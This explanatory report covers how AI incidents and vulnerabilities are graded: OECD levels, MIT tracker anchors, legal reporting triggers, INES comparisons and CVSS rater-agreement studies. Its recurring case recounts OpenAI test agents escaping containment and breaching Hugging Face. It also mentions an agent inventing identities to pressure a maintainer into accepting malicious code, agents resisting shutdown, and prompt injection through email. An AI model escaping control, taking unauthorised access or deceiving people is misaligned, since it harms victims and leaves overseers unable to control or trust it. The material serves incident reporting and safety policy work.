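Raters can grade an AI incident by the harm it actually caused, whereas they grade a vulnerability by what an attacker could do with it. Incidents can still be hard to grade because the facts are often not known until later and the harms are of different kinds.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said the company was still checking whether customer data had been reached. According to a Reuters report cited in Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), OpenAI didn't realise that its own agents were responsible until nearly a week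 after the intrusion. On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had breached several other services too. Hugging Face's fuller account, summarised in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, listed further systems and data the agents had reached, including five customer datasets, production clusters and some source code repositories. Anyone who rated the incident's severity on 16 July would have had to reconsider the rating at least twice before the end of the month.

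Most of these details came from Hugging Face, the victim. By 29 July it had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had published seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI was still working with outside advisers that day to determine the effect on third parties (OpenAI, 2026).

The intrusion also shows that AI incidents cause different kinds of harm. It took up Hugging Face's time and money, but people were alarmed because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. Other AI incidents have involved deaths, discrimination or fake sexual images, and no single unit measures all of these harms.

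### The OECD's levels

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has the most widely discussed definitions. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out five:

| Level | Definition |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or a disaster |
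| AI incident | An event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
| Serious AI incident | The same, but with a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
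| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope |

Near misses count as hazards. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and a company's financial or reputational losses count as harm to property.

These five categories form two ordinal scales, one for potential harm and one for actual harm. A chatbot that nearly causes a death is a serious hazard, while one that leaks a customer's address is an incident, and the definitions don't rank one above the other. They also leave "serious" mostly undefined. A death is always serious, but each jurisdiction may set its own threshold for harm to property or rights.

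*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes a 29-question OECD form that uses these levels. Whoever files the report chooses the severity, and this could be a regulator, a user, a victim or an employee of the company that built the system. Severity is one of seven mandatory answers. The form has no "unknown" option, although a reporter can choose "other" and explain. The number of deaths, injuries or people affected is optional, so a report can be complete with a severity level and no figures to support it.

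The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents from news stories. Software uses these stories to write the summaries and the reasons for each label, so a rating depends on what journalists knew when they wrote.

### CSET and the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harms and near harms from AI. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether to include it. Some entries have classifications based on a framework from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 214 incidents had these classifications.

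CSET separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as bias or a breach of privacy, and harm that occurred from harm that may occur. But CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* lists severity and spread only as future features. The closest field to a severity rating is the "AI tangible harm level", which a trained annotator records (AI Incident Database). Its levels describe how imminent the harm was, so a broken finger and a fatal crash can both count as harm that occurred.

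The database handles missing facts better than the OECD's form does. It accepts alleged harms, and its editors have introduced labels for how confident they are that an AI system caused the harm.

Without a standard severity scale, researchers have to devise their own measures. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) studied self-driving vehicle incidents from 2014 to 2025. It used a field about national security impact as a stand-in for severity and gave each level a numeric weight, loosely following the scale US police use for road crash injuries. The number of incidents had levelled off, but the weighted total seemed to be rising. The evidence for that rise is weak (p = 0.078, above the usual 0.05 threshold), and different weights could strengthen or remove the trend. The paper recommends a standard severity scale for future reporting.

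### The MIT tracker's five levels

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to add severity ratings, which the database lacks. According to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker covers 1,600 of the database's incidents. Mylius (2025) describes the original version in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. The model first summarised the reports and listed the harms. In a second request, it rated each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes.

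The scale has five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic, in each of 13 categories of harm. Ten categories come from CSET's work, and the tracker's designers added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation, as MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* describes. An adapted set of anchors for the original ten appears in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts. These are four of the ten columns, condensed from the version that MIT FutureTech published:

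| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Infrastructure | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or brief local disruption | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate to significant local disruption | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Regional disruption, or failure of a critical service | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
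| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Regional to national collapse | More than 1 million people, up to a society-wide loss of privacy |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Continental to global collapse | A total surveillance state |

These anchors are far more specific than the OECD's, and a rater who knows the facts can often look up the level. But a loss of $50 billion has no level, because Severe stops at $10 billion and Catastrophic starts at $100 billion. An accident that kills 200 people also gets the same level as one that kills 900,000.

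Mylius says a level in one category isn't meant to equal the same level in another. But in the survey, experts who expected several kinds of harm had to use the highest level among them, which only makes sense if levels are roughly equal across categories.

When a report has little detail, the tracker's model gives a confidence rating along with its classification. The severity level doesn't show that information is missing, because Negligible includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated. An incident that hurt nobody therefore gets the same level as one whose report doesn't say whether anyone was hurt. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) used an export of the tracker's data that was more informative on this point, with a 0 to 5 scale and separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm.

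The tracker also rates one incident at a time, which misses harms that build up. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found this problem when testing a similar scale on ten cases. In one, users of the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. In another, OpenAI reported that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. On the scale's numerical anchors, both cases scored level 3 in several categories but reached level 4, the threshold for escalation, in none. The scale had no rule for combining several 3s.

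Gomez and colleagues counted many small events as one large one, which put both cases over the threshold. This seems right for the images, since it makes little sense to assess a large number of them one at a time. It is harder to justify from the wording of the anchors, so they also ask for better descriptions of psychological harm. For ongoing harms, they suggest monitoring the rate and raising an alert when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud.

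### When the law requires a report

Legal categories are cruder than these scales because they are used to decide a yes-or-no question. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by four kinds of outcome, which *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) quotes. They closely match the OECD's definition of a serious incident, except that the OECD requires a *serious* violation of rights, while the Act counts any infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 narrows the Act's criterion to infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale.

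The Act's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models adds a deadline for cybersecurity breaches. California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced models, uses the term "critical safety incident".

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days in general; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
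| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | The same outcomes, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest |
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; theft of or tampering with weights that leads to actual harm, such as injury; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

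Under SB 53, a risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Anyone can check whether an incident meets these thresholds, but they are very high. Gomez and colleagues point out that a breach causing documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below both. The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold that is harder to apply, because a developer may have no way to tell whether harm to somebody's health was "serious".

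EU rules for financial firms under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) fall in between. The thresholds include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and more than €100,000 in losses. Firms must also add together incidents with the same root cause, which neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires.

Almost all of these triggers apply only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues identify only one clear exception in SB 53, which covers models that deceive their developers. Triggers based on harm can miss the theft of a model's weights, because the developer may detect the theft but never learn what the thief did with them, while the people who could observe the eventual harm don't know about the theft. International health rules handle a similar problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

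Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune (2026) that no current policy on frontier AI would have required anyone to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Nobody died, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The EU code's five-day category for cybersecurity breaches might apply, but it's debatable whether it covers an in-house test. Even if it does, the code's deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved, and OpenAI took nearly a week to learn this.

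### Grading the Hugging Face intrusion

Under the OECD's definitions, the intrusion was an AI incident. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and took data, and the costs to the company count as harm to property. The intrusion wasn't clearly a serious incident, because nobody was hurt and the company recovered.

The OECD's own monitor reached the same level for a different reason. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) labelled the event an "AI incident" because it disrupted critical infrastructure, though it is arguable whether a website that hosts AI models qualifies. The summary, written before Hugging Face identified the five customer datasets, also stated that the agents had stolen no customer data. A week later the monitor had a second record of the same intrusion, so a count of records would include it twice. The second record, OECD's *OpenAI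 AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), mentioned four more platforms and added human rights to the types of harm.

On the MIT anchors, physical harm was Negligible. The customer datasets seem to have held benchmark challenges and solutions, so privacy harm was probably Negligible too, unless the search metadata that the agents reached identified people. The rating therefore depends on the financial cost. Hugging Face had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions by the agents and secure its credentials, which surely cost more than $10,000. That makes the incident Minor, or Substantial if the cost exceeded $1 million.

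The potential harm could be graded higher, because the agents had credentials and access to production clusters at Hugging Face, whose models many other companies download. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models. If they had planted malicious code in popular ones, it could have spread to a great many companies, and losses above $100 million would be graded Severe.

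| | Harm that happened | Harm that could have followed |
|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions | Incident | Serious hazard |
| MIT anchors | Minor or Substantial | Severe |

Porcaro makes the same contrast, calling the reported loss of data "fairly benign" while warning about what such agents could do next. Which column to use depends on the purpose. Actual harm matters most for compensation and for statistics on how much damage AI does. Potential harm matters more to people trying to prevent the next escape, because the harm in July may have been low partly through luck. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, notes that Hugging Face was an unusual target because it used AI for its own defence, and that other organisations might have fared worse.

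A rating of potential harm depends on how many further steps the rater imagines. Tampering with public models was perhaps one step away from what the agents did. If the rater allows several more steps, almost any escape could end in catastrophe. Raters should therefore name the event that didn't happen and say what prevented it. Reporters can record both actual and potential harm on the OECD's form by selecting more than one severity level, but the form has no separate boxes for the two.

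Gomez and colleagues' framework avoids the guesswork for a few kinds of event. It immediately escalates any loss of developer control, regardless of the harm. The July intrusion would presumably have qualified, so it would have received the most urgent of the framework's three outcomes even with a harm rating of Minor.

### Scales for loss of control

Some newer schemes grade incidents on criteria other than harm. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sorts incidents into four tiers by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stay within the bounds of their task, and the highest covers agents that resist an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. So an agent that hides a trivial mistake from determined investigators would rank above one that openly deletes a company's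 database.

The Institute for Security and Technology uses warning levels from 0 to 5. Its 2026 report *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the Hugging Face intrusion at Level 2, together with break-ins by Anthropic's models during tests and a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported. In the last case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code.

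Level 2 is hard to reconcile with the Institute for Security and Technology's own definitions. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* reserves Level 2 for isolated or sporadic incidents, and Level 3 for several incidents with a consistent pattern across deployments. The institute found the same pattern, unauthorised acquisition of resources, in all of these cases. The description of Level 4 includes three or more warning signs in a single case, and the institute counts three in the British one. It also includes "the occurrence of measurable harm", which the Hugging Face intrusion arguably meets. Level 2 or 3 is reasonable if Level 4 requires every item in its description, but two of the incidents belong at Level 4 if one item is enough. The wording is ambiguous on this point, so two careful raters who agree on all the facts could still give ratings two levels apart.

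*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) places scenarios on two separate axes. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard the event is to interrupt. The Hugging Face intrusion would be low on both, since the company contained it within days. An agent that copied itself to thousands of computers and did nothing else would be low on severity but high on persistence.

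### Would a nuclear-style scale work?

People who want a single public number for AI incidents often have in mind something like the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced in 1990. It has seven levels, and each is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. According to the European Nuclear Society, raters consider an event's effect on people and the environment, on the barriers that hold radiation in, and on "defence in depth", the layers of protection between a fault and an accident.

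The defence-in-depth criterion in INES lets raters record a near miss without counting it as damage. A failure of defence in depth alone can't be rated above level 3. An AI scale could copy that limit, which would stop raters from treating every escape as a potential catastrophe.

Each INES level is meant to be ten times as severe as the one below it, but ratings have not consistently followed that rule, even though radiation can be measured. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) compared the levels with quantitative measures of nuclear accidents. To fit the trend, the Fukushima disaster would have needed a score of 10.6, but the scale stops at 7, a gap equal to a factor of about 4,000 in severity. Some events rated level 3 belonged at level 2. In its guidance, the IAEA also warns against using INES to compare the safety of facilities or countries, or to trigger an emergency response. A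 similar AI scale would therefore be a poor basis for reporting deadlines.

No AI scale appears to copy INES outright. The nearest is a set of six Harm Severity Levels in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which counts deaths, dollars of damage and lost jobs, and adds written descriptions for harms such as geopolitical conflict. Level 1 includes a diplomatic dispute that leads to small trade sanctions, and level 6 includes nuclear war between major powers. The upper limits come from multiplying Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it:

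Upper limit of level *n* = F(8) × F(9) × … × F(*n* + 7), rounded.

F(8) is 21 and F(9) is 34, so before rounding the first two limits are 21 and 714. The next four are 39,270, about 3.5 million, about 500 million and about 117 billion. Read as deaths, the last limit is many times the world's population. The steps grow from 34-fold to 233-fold, much steeper than those of INES. The stated reason is that AI's effects can cascade through society, but a cascade makes large harms more likely, which is no reason to make the levels wider. The starting point in the sequence was also chosen to give convenient ranges.

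The MIT anchors for financial loss already rise about a hundredfold per level, so splitting each level in two would give tenfold steps. Tenfold steps would also work for deaths or for the number of people whose data leaked. They wouldn't work for discrimination or damage to democratic norms, because nobody can say what ten times as much of either would be. A tenfold scale for AI incidents would therefore need a separate count for each countable harm, and levels described in words for the rest.

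It would also have to count barriers. For the Hugging Face intrusion, those would include OpenAI's test environment, Hugging Face's outer defences and the monitoring that eventually caught the agents. Suppose that each safeguard stops nine attempts in ten, and that they fail independently. Losing one then makes a disaster ten times as likely, so a scale could add one level for each lost safeguard and keep its tenfold steps. (This would measure likelihood, so the result would be closer to risk than to severity.)

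Neither assumption holds well for AI agents. An agent skilled enough to defeat one safeguard is more likely to defeat the next. The strength of a safeguard also depends on the model it is meant to contain. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI disclosed that earlier models had met the same obstacle in the test environment and given up, so a barrier that stopped them failed against a later model.

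## Do different raters reach the same rating?

Microsoft and NIST put the Copilot flaw in different severity bands, and two careful raters could place the same loss-of-control incident two levels apart. These examples show that raters can disagree, but not how often. Researchers measure that by having several people rate the same cases and comparing the ratings. Most of these studies cover ordinary software flaws, but a 2026 study covers threats to AI agents.

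### Why 85% agreement can be poor

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases to which two raters give the same rating. It can be high even when the raters can't agree on which cases are serious. Suppose two raters label the same 100 flaws Low or High:

| | Rater B: Low | Rater B: High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: Low | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Rater A: High | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

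The two raters agreed on 85 flaws, nearly all of which both rated Low. Of the 20 flaws that at least one rater rated High, only five were rated High by both.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck. Rater A uses Low for 88% of the flaws and Rater B for 87%. If they handed out labels at random in those proportions, they would both say Low with probability 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.7656 and both say High with probability 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.0156. They would therefore agree on 78% of the flaws without looking at any of them. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters filled:

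kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement) = (0.85 − 0.7812) ÷ (1 − 0.7812) = 0.31.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the two raters had agreed on Low for 43 flaws and High for 42, with the same 15 disagreements, kappa would have been 0.70.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that shop and pay on a user's behalf, is an extreme example of high agreement with a low kappa. Two outside annotators judged whether each of 16 threats in a catalogue was distinct from the others. One answered "distinct" 16 times and the other 15 times. They agreed on 94% of the threats, yet kappa works out at exactly 0, because someone who always answered "distinct" without reading the threats would have matched the second annotator just as often. This is a little unfair to the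 annotators, who may well have been right but had no chance to show that they could tell the categories apart, since almost every threat fell into one of them.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement).

Observed disagreement is the average difference between ratings of the same case, and expected disagreement is the average difference between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. For the 100 flaws, alpha is 0.32, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it works with any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and can count Low versus Critical as a bigger disagreement than Low versus Medium.

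Gwet's coefficient (AC1, or AC2 when it gives partial credit for near misses) assumes that raters agree by luck much less often when one rating dominates. For the same 100 flaws, it is 0.81. A researcher could honestly report 0.31 or 0.81 for the same ratings, so an agreement figure means little unless the reader knows which statistic was used and how varied the cases were.

### How grouping scores raises agreement

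If two people pick whole numbers from 1 to 10 at random, they match 10% of the time. If the numbers are grouped into Low (1 to 3), Medium (4 to 6), High (7 to 8) and Critical (9 to 10), the same random picks fall in the same band 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 26% of the time.

Grouping has the same effect on raters who know what they are doing. Here are invented scores for ten flaws:

| Flaw | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
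|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Rater B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 9 |

The raters give the same number to three flaws but the same band to nine. Kappa rises from 0.21 for the numbers to 0.86 for the bands, because ordinary kappa counts 9 against 10 as just as large a disagreement as 1 against 10. Alpha, if it takes the distance between ratings into account, is almost the same for the numbers (0.94) and the bands (0.95). Neither rater changed any judgements, but most of their small differences disappear when the numbers are grouped into bands. One difference looks larger, because the ratings of 6 and 7 for flaw 5 become Medium and High.

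A bug bar with four levels would therefore probably show higher percentage agreement than a ten-point scale, even if its level descriptions were useless. To show that the descriptions help, a study would have to group the ten-point scores into four levels or use a statistic that accounts for how far apart the ratings are.

### How 196 people scored the same flaws

In the winter of 2020–21, Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 people who used CVSS in their work. The participants averaged more than six years' experience with the system. Each used version 3.1 to score four flaws from a set of eight, all in ordinary software, based only on a short description of each.

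In two very similar flaws, a malformed image inside a PDF lets an attacker run code on the victim's computer, through Google Chrome in one case and Adobe Acrobat in the other. Participants disagreed about the Attack Vector, which is where the attacker has to be. For Chrome, about 70% chose Network and 30% chose Local. For Acrobat, about 40% chose Network and 60% chose Local. One participant reasoned that the PDF comes from the network, while another thought this didn't count because the flaw wasn't in the software that handles network traffic. FIRST's own examples give Network for Chrome and Local for Acrobat, so about 30% of participants were wrong about Chrome and about 40% were wrong about Acrobat.

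Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which compares how spread out the ratings are with how spread out they would be if people chose levels at random:

Finn's coefficient = 1 − (variance of the ratings ÷ variance of random ratings).

Random ratings on a scale of 1 to 4 have a variance of 1.25. The Chrome ratings have a variance of 0.84, which gives a coefficient of 0.33. The coefficient for Acrobat is 0.21. Wunder and colleagues classify both coefficients as poor.

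A flaw in a banking app got a Finn's coefficient of 0.75, or "moderate", although 66 people chose Network, 29 Adjacent and 4 Local, a split about as bad as those for Chrome and Acrobat. As Wunder and colleagues explain, the coefficient assumes equally spaced levels. Adjacent is one step from Network and Local is two, so a disagreement between Network and Adjacent counts for less than one between Network and Local. But the CVSS formula puts Adjacent much closer to Local than to Network, so choosing Adjacent instead of Network lowers the score nearly as much as choosing Local. If distance is ignored, two participants picked at random would match 53% of the time on the banking app, 58% on Chrome and 51% on Acrobat, which suggests that the banking app's higher coefficient comes mostly from the assumed spacing.

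Participants disagreed about how to rate User Interaction for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in the browser of someone visiting a website. In the stored version, the code sits on a page and runs for everyone who opens it. Of 97 participants, 57 said this version requires the victim to do something and 40 said it doesn't, for an agreement coefficient of 0.02. FIRST counts visiting the page as doing something. Participants agreed somewhat more about the reflected version, in which the victim has to follow a malicious link.

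Raters agreed least on Scope. For all five flaws that Wunder and colleagues analysed on this metric, roughly 60% of participants chose Unchanged and 40% chose Changed, and the agreement coefficient was below 0.1. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Scope is also one of the two metrics that Microsoft and NIST rated differently for the Copilot flaw.

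The paper concentrates on these three metrics, but the study's published counts, *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*, cover all eight, as well as the severity bands. From them one can work out how often two participants picked at random would give the same answer:

| What participants chose | Levels | Average match over the eight flaws | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileges Required | 3 | 74% | 59–96% |
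| Attack Vector | 4 | 73% | 51–92% |
| Attack Complexity | 2 | 65% | 50–83% |
| User Interaction | 2 | 64% | 50–80% |
| Scope | 2 | 58% | 52–75% |
| Integrity | 3 | 58% | 42–90% |
| Confidentiality | 3 | 56% | 39–88% |
| Availability | 3 | 56% | 35–78% |
| Resulting severity band | 5 | 41% | 32–51% |

Having fewer levels doesn't guarantee agreement. Participants agreed more often on Attack Vector, which has four levels, than on Scope, which has two, even though two people guessing at random would match half the time on Scope and only a quarter of the time on Attack Vector. For some of the web flaws, more than 90% of participants chose Network as the Attack Vector, so raters can use four levels consistently when the case fits one of them.

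The last three metrics describe consequences, so raters' poor agreement on them is more worrying than the trouble with Scope. For stored cross-site scripting, 23 people rated the loss of availability High, 29 Low and 45 None, which means they disagreed about whether the flaw affected availability at all.

Two participants would put the same flaw in the same severity band only 41% of the time. Five of the eight flaws received every rating from None to Critical. Krippendorff's alpha, weighted by the distance between bands, is about 0.16. Alpha is low partly because the eight flaws didn't differ much in severity (83% of the ratings were Medium or High), but that doesn't explain why only 41% of paired ratings matched.

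Some participants appear to have chosen the score before the metrics. One of the eight cases was a missing protection for browser cookies, which makes other attacks easier but causes no damage by itself. Someone who wanted a low score for a weakness of this kind admitted to "arbitrarily selecting Physical attack vector", which means that the attacker has to touch the machine. Anyone who used that vector to learn about the flaw would have been badly misled. Raters are likely to face the same temptation with AI failures that CVSS wasn't designed for, since they can adjust whichever metric brings the result closer to the score they want.

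Of the 196 participants, 169 agreed that CVSS scores depend on who calculates them, and 146 still called CVSS useful for managing vulnerabilities.

### The same people nine months later

Wunder and colleagues then repeated the test with 59 of the participants. Each person rated four flaws, two of which they had already rated nine months earlier. The second time, 68% of the participants gave at least one of those two flaws a different severity rating.

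This figure counts people, and it sounds worse than the share of ratings that changed, which was 43% (51 of 118 repeated ratings). If each rating had a 43% chance of changing, about 68% of people would change at least one of their two ratings, so both figures reflect the same inconsistency. Participants raised 27 ratings and lowered 24, which suggests they hadn't become generally stricter or more lenient.

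| Flaw | Same person, nine months apart | Two different people, first survey |
|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting | 59% | 36% |
| Server reveals its software version | 66% | 51% |
| Adobe Acrobat | 56% | 50% |
| Missing cookie protection | 44% | 32% |
| All four, weighted by number of repeats | 57% | 42% |

These percentages, calculated from the published counts, are the shares of rating pairs in the same severity band. People matched their own earlier ratings only somewhat more often than they matched other people's. Much of the disagreement in the first survey therefore came from inconsistency in each person's ratings rather than from settled differences of opinion. A company that gave all its scoring to one person would eliminate differences between raters, but that person's ratings could still vary a good deal from month to month.

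The study probably overstates how much CVSS users disagree in ordinary work. Wunder and colleagues chose common types of flaw that experts said caused arguments. The short descriptions also left out things a rater would normally know, such as what data a system holds. Participants complained about missing context 67 times for the three impact metrics, but only 20 times for Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope together. Most participants could also turn to colleagues at work. A typical evaluation there involved three people, and 55% of participants said that co-workers always or often reviewed their scores.

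The participants were also volunteers, mostly men, and many lived in Germany, the United States or Britain. The survey excluded anyone who knew CVSS but had stopped using it. Only 59 of the 115 people whom Wunder and colleagues contacted again took part in the repeat survey.

### Are the raters or the definitions at fault?

Earlier studies measured raters' accuracy against an official score instead of comparing raters with each other. In *An expert-based investigation of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2015), Holm and Afridi had 384 people score ten flaws each using CVSS version 2. According to Wunder and colleagues, 38% of the ratings differed in severity from those in NVD. NVD's scores could be wrong, so some of the 38% may have been more accurate.

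In *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*, Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020) tested whether security expertise helps people score flaws accurately. They recruited 35 computing students with no security training, 19 students who had specialised in security, and 19 security professionals. After a short seminar on CVSS version 3, each participant had 90 minutes to score 30 ordinary software flaws. The study treated the scores given by the expert group that maintains CVSS as correct.

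On some metrics, participants gave the wrong answer in 30% to 60% of cases, depending on the group, though they were usually off by only one level. Security training reduced errors on most metrics. The professionals were no more accurate than the trained students, except on User Interaction. Allodi and colleagues left out Scope, probably the hardest metric to rate, because the designers of CVSS were arguing about it.

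Their example of a Windows flaw shows how a score can conceal these errors. An attacker could run code by getting someone to open a malformed fax cover page. Allodi and colleagues printed the answers of one randomly chosen person from each group. Assuming that Scope is Unchanged, the formula gives these scores:

| Rater | Metrics wrong, out of seven | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS expert group | – | 7.8 (High) |
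| Security professional | 1 | 8.4 (High) |
| Student with security training | 1 | 7.3 (High) |
| Student without security training | 7 | 5.0 (Medium) |

The professional and the trained student disagreed on two metrics but still chose the same band. The untrained student reported being confident and got everything wrong, but missed by only one band because some errors raised the score and others lowered it.

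Wunder and colleagues' survey also found that people who had used CVSS for longer were no more accurate. All the personal factors together accounted for about 12% of the variation in accuracy. People scored more accurately if they consulted the official documents while scoring, but about 30% of respondents had never read them.

Many participants were in effect rating different things. Under CVSS, raters should judge impact by the reasonable worst case. Only 65 of the 196 participants said they usually did so, while 121 considered a realistic scenario instead. For an AI assistant, the two can differ greatly. A planted instruction might realistically expose one unimportant email, but at worst it might expose a company's whole archive. Similarly, 112 participants counted access to data under Availability, which officially covers only whether the service works.

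CVSS users choose between written categories, so the studies are evidence against poorly defined categories in any scale, including a bug bar. They are not evidence for bug bars over numeric scores.

In Microsoft's AI bug bar, for example, whether the victim has to click can decide between a rating of Critical and one of Important. The people who split 57 to 40 over stored cross-site scripting knew that the victim had to visit a page, but they disagreed about whether a visit counted as interaction. Raters of an AI flaw could have the same disagreement about a user who asks an assistant to summarise an inbox and so makes it read the attacker's email. Microsoft can prevent this by saying which everyday actions count, as its Windows bar does for following links.

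A bug bar asks for fewer judgements, so raters have fewer chances to disagree. CVSS asks for eight, which is how agreement of 56% to 74% on each metric became 41% on the severity band. But each judgement in a bug bar matters more, because choosing the wrong row can change the severity level, whereas one wrong metric in CVSS often leaves the band unchanged.

### Did version 4.0 help?

CVSS 4.0 changed two of the three metrics that Wunder and colleagues found troublesome, replacing Scope and adding a level to User Interaction. These changes seem likely to help, but raters now have to distinguish three levels of interaction instead of two.

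The lab at FAU, a German university, that ran the earlier survey also set out to test version 4. Its *Survey on consistency of CVSSv4* invited people to take part until June 2024, but the lab does not seem to have published the results. *Consistency of CVSS*, the lab's summary of this research, still covered only version 3.1 in July 2026. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026), which compares the scores that different organisations publish, also still uses version 3.1.

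### Agreement on threats to AI agents

Aviv and colleagues provide some evidence on version 4.0 and, more importantly, on AI. They listed 48 threats to AI agents that buy things for people under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, and one person rated the threats with AIVSS 0.5, an early version. Eight other people from universities and industry then rated a sample of 25 to test whether they would reach the same severity bands.

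Every rater rated five of the threats, and each half of the group rated ten more. For each threat, a rater answered 21 questions covering 11 CVSS 4.0 metrics and AIVSS's 10 agent factors. Aviv and colleagues calculated the scores and bands from these answers, and the raters never saw a score or chose a band themselves.

| Measure of agreement on the band | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
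| Pairs of raters who match | 92.3% | 84.6–98.0% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.52–0.98 |
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.98 | 0.96–1.00 |

The eight raters also chose the same band as the original rater in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%). This is far better than the CVSS users' 41% match and alpha of 0.16. It is encouraging that people can rate hypothetical AI threats this consistently.

Part of the improvement may come from the instructions. Aviv and colleagues fixed the type of system for each threat, so raters didn't have to guess the context. Their scoring method specifies the kind of impact for each attacker's goal, so an unauthorised payment, for example, counts as a loss of integrity. It applies the non-determinism factor only to attacks that depend on a language model's decision. The raters also practised on two examples. Wunder and colleagues' participants had none of this help.

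The rest of the agreement may come from how the score is calculated. Version 0.5 of AIVSS averages the CVSS score and the sum of the ten factors, then multiplies the result by 0.97 for threats with a demonstrated attack. Averaging makes the highest scores hard to reach. Even a threat with a CVSS score of 10 needs 8.5 of the ten factor points to be rated Critical, and only eight of the 48 threats reached High. Because most threats fall into the lower bands, raters will often reach the same rating.

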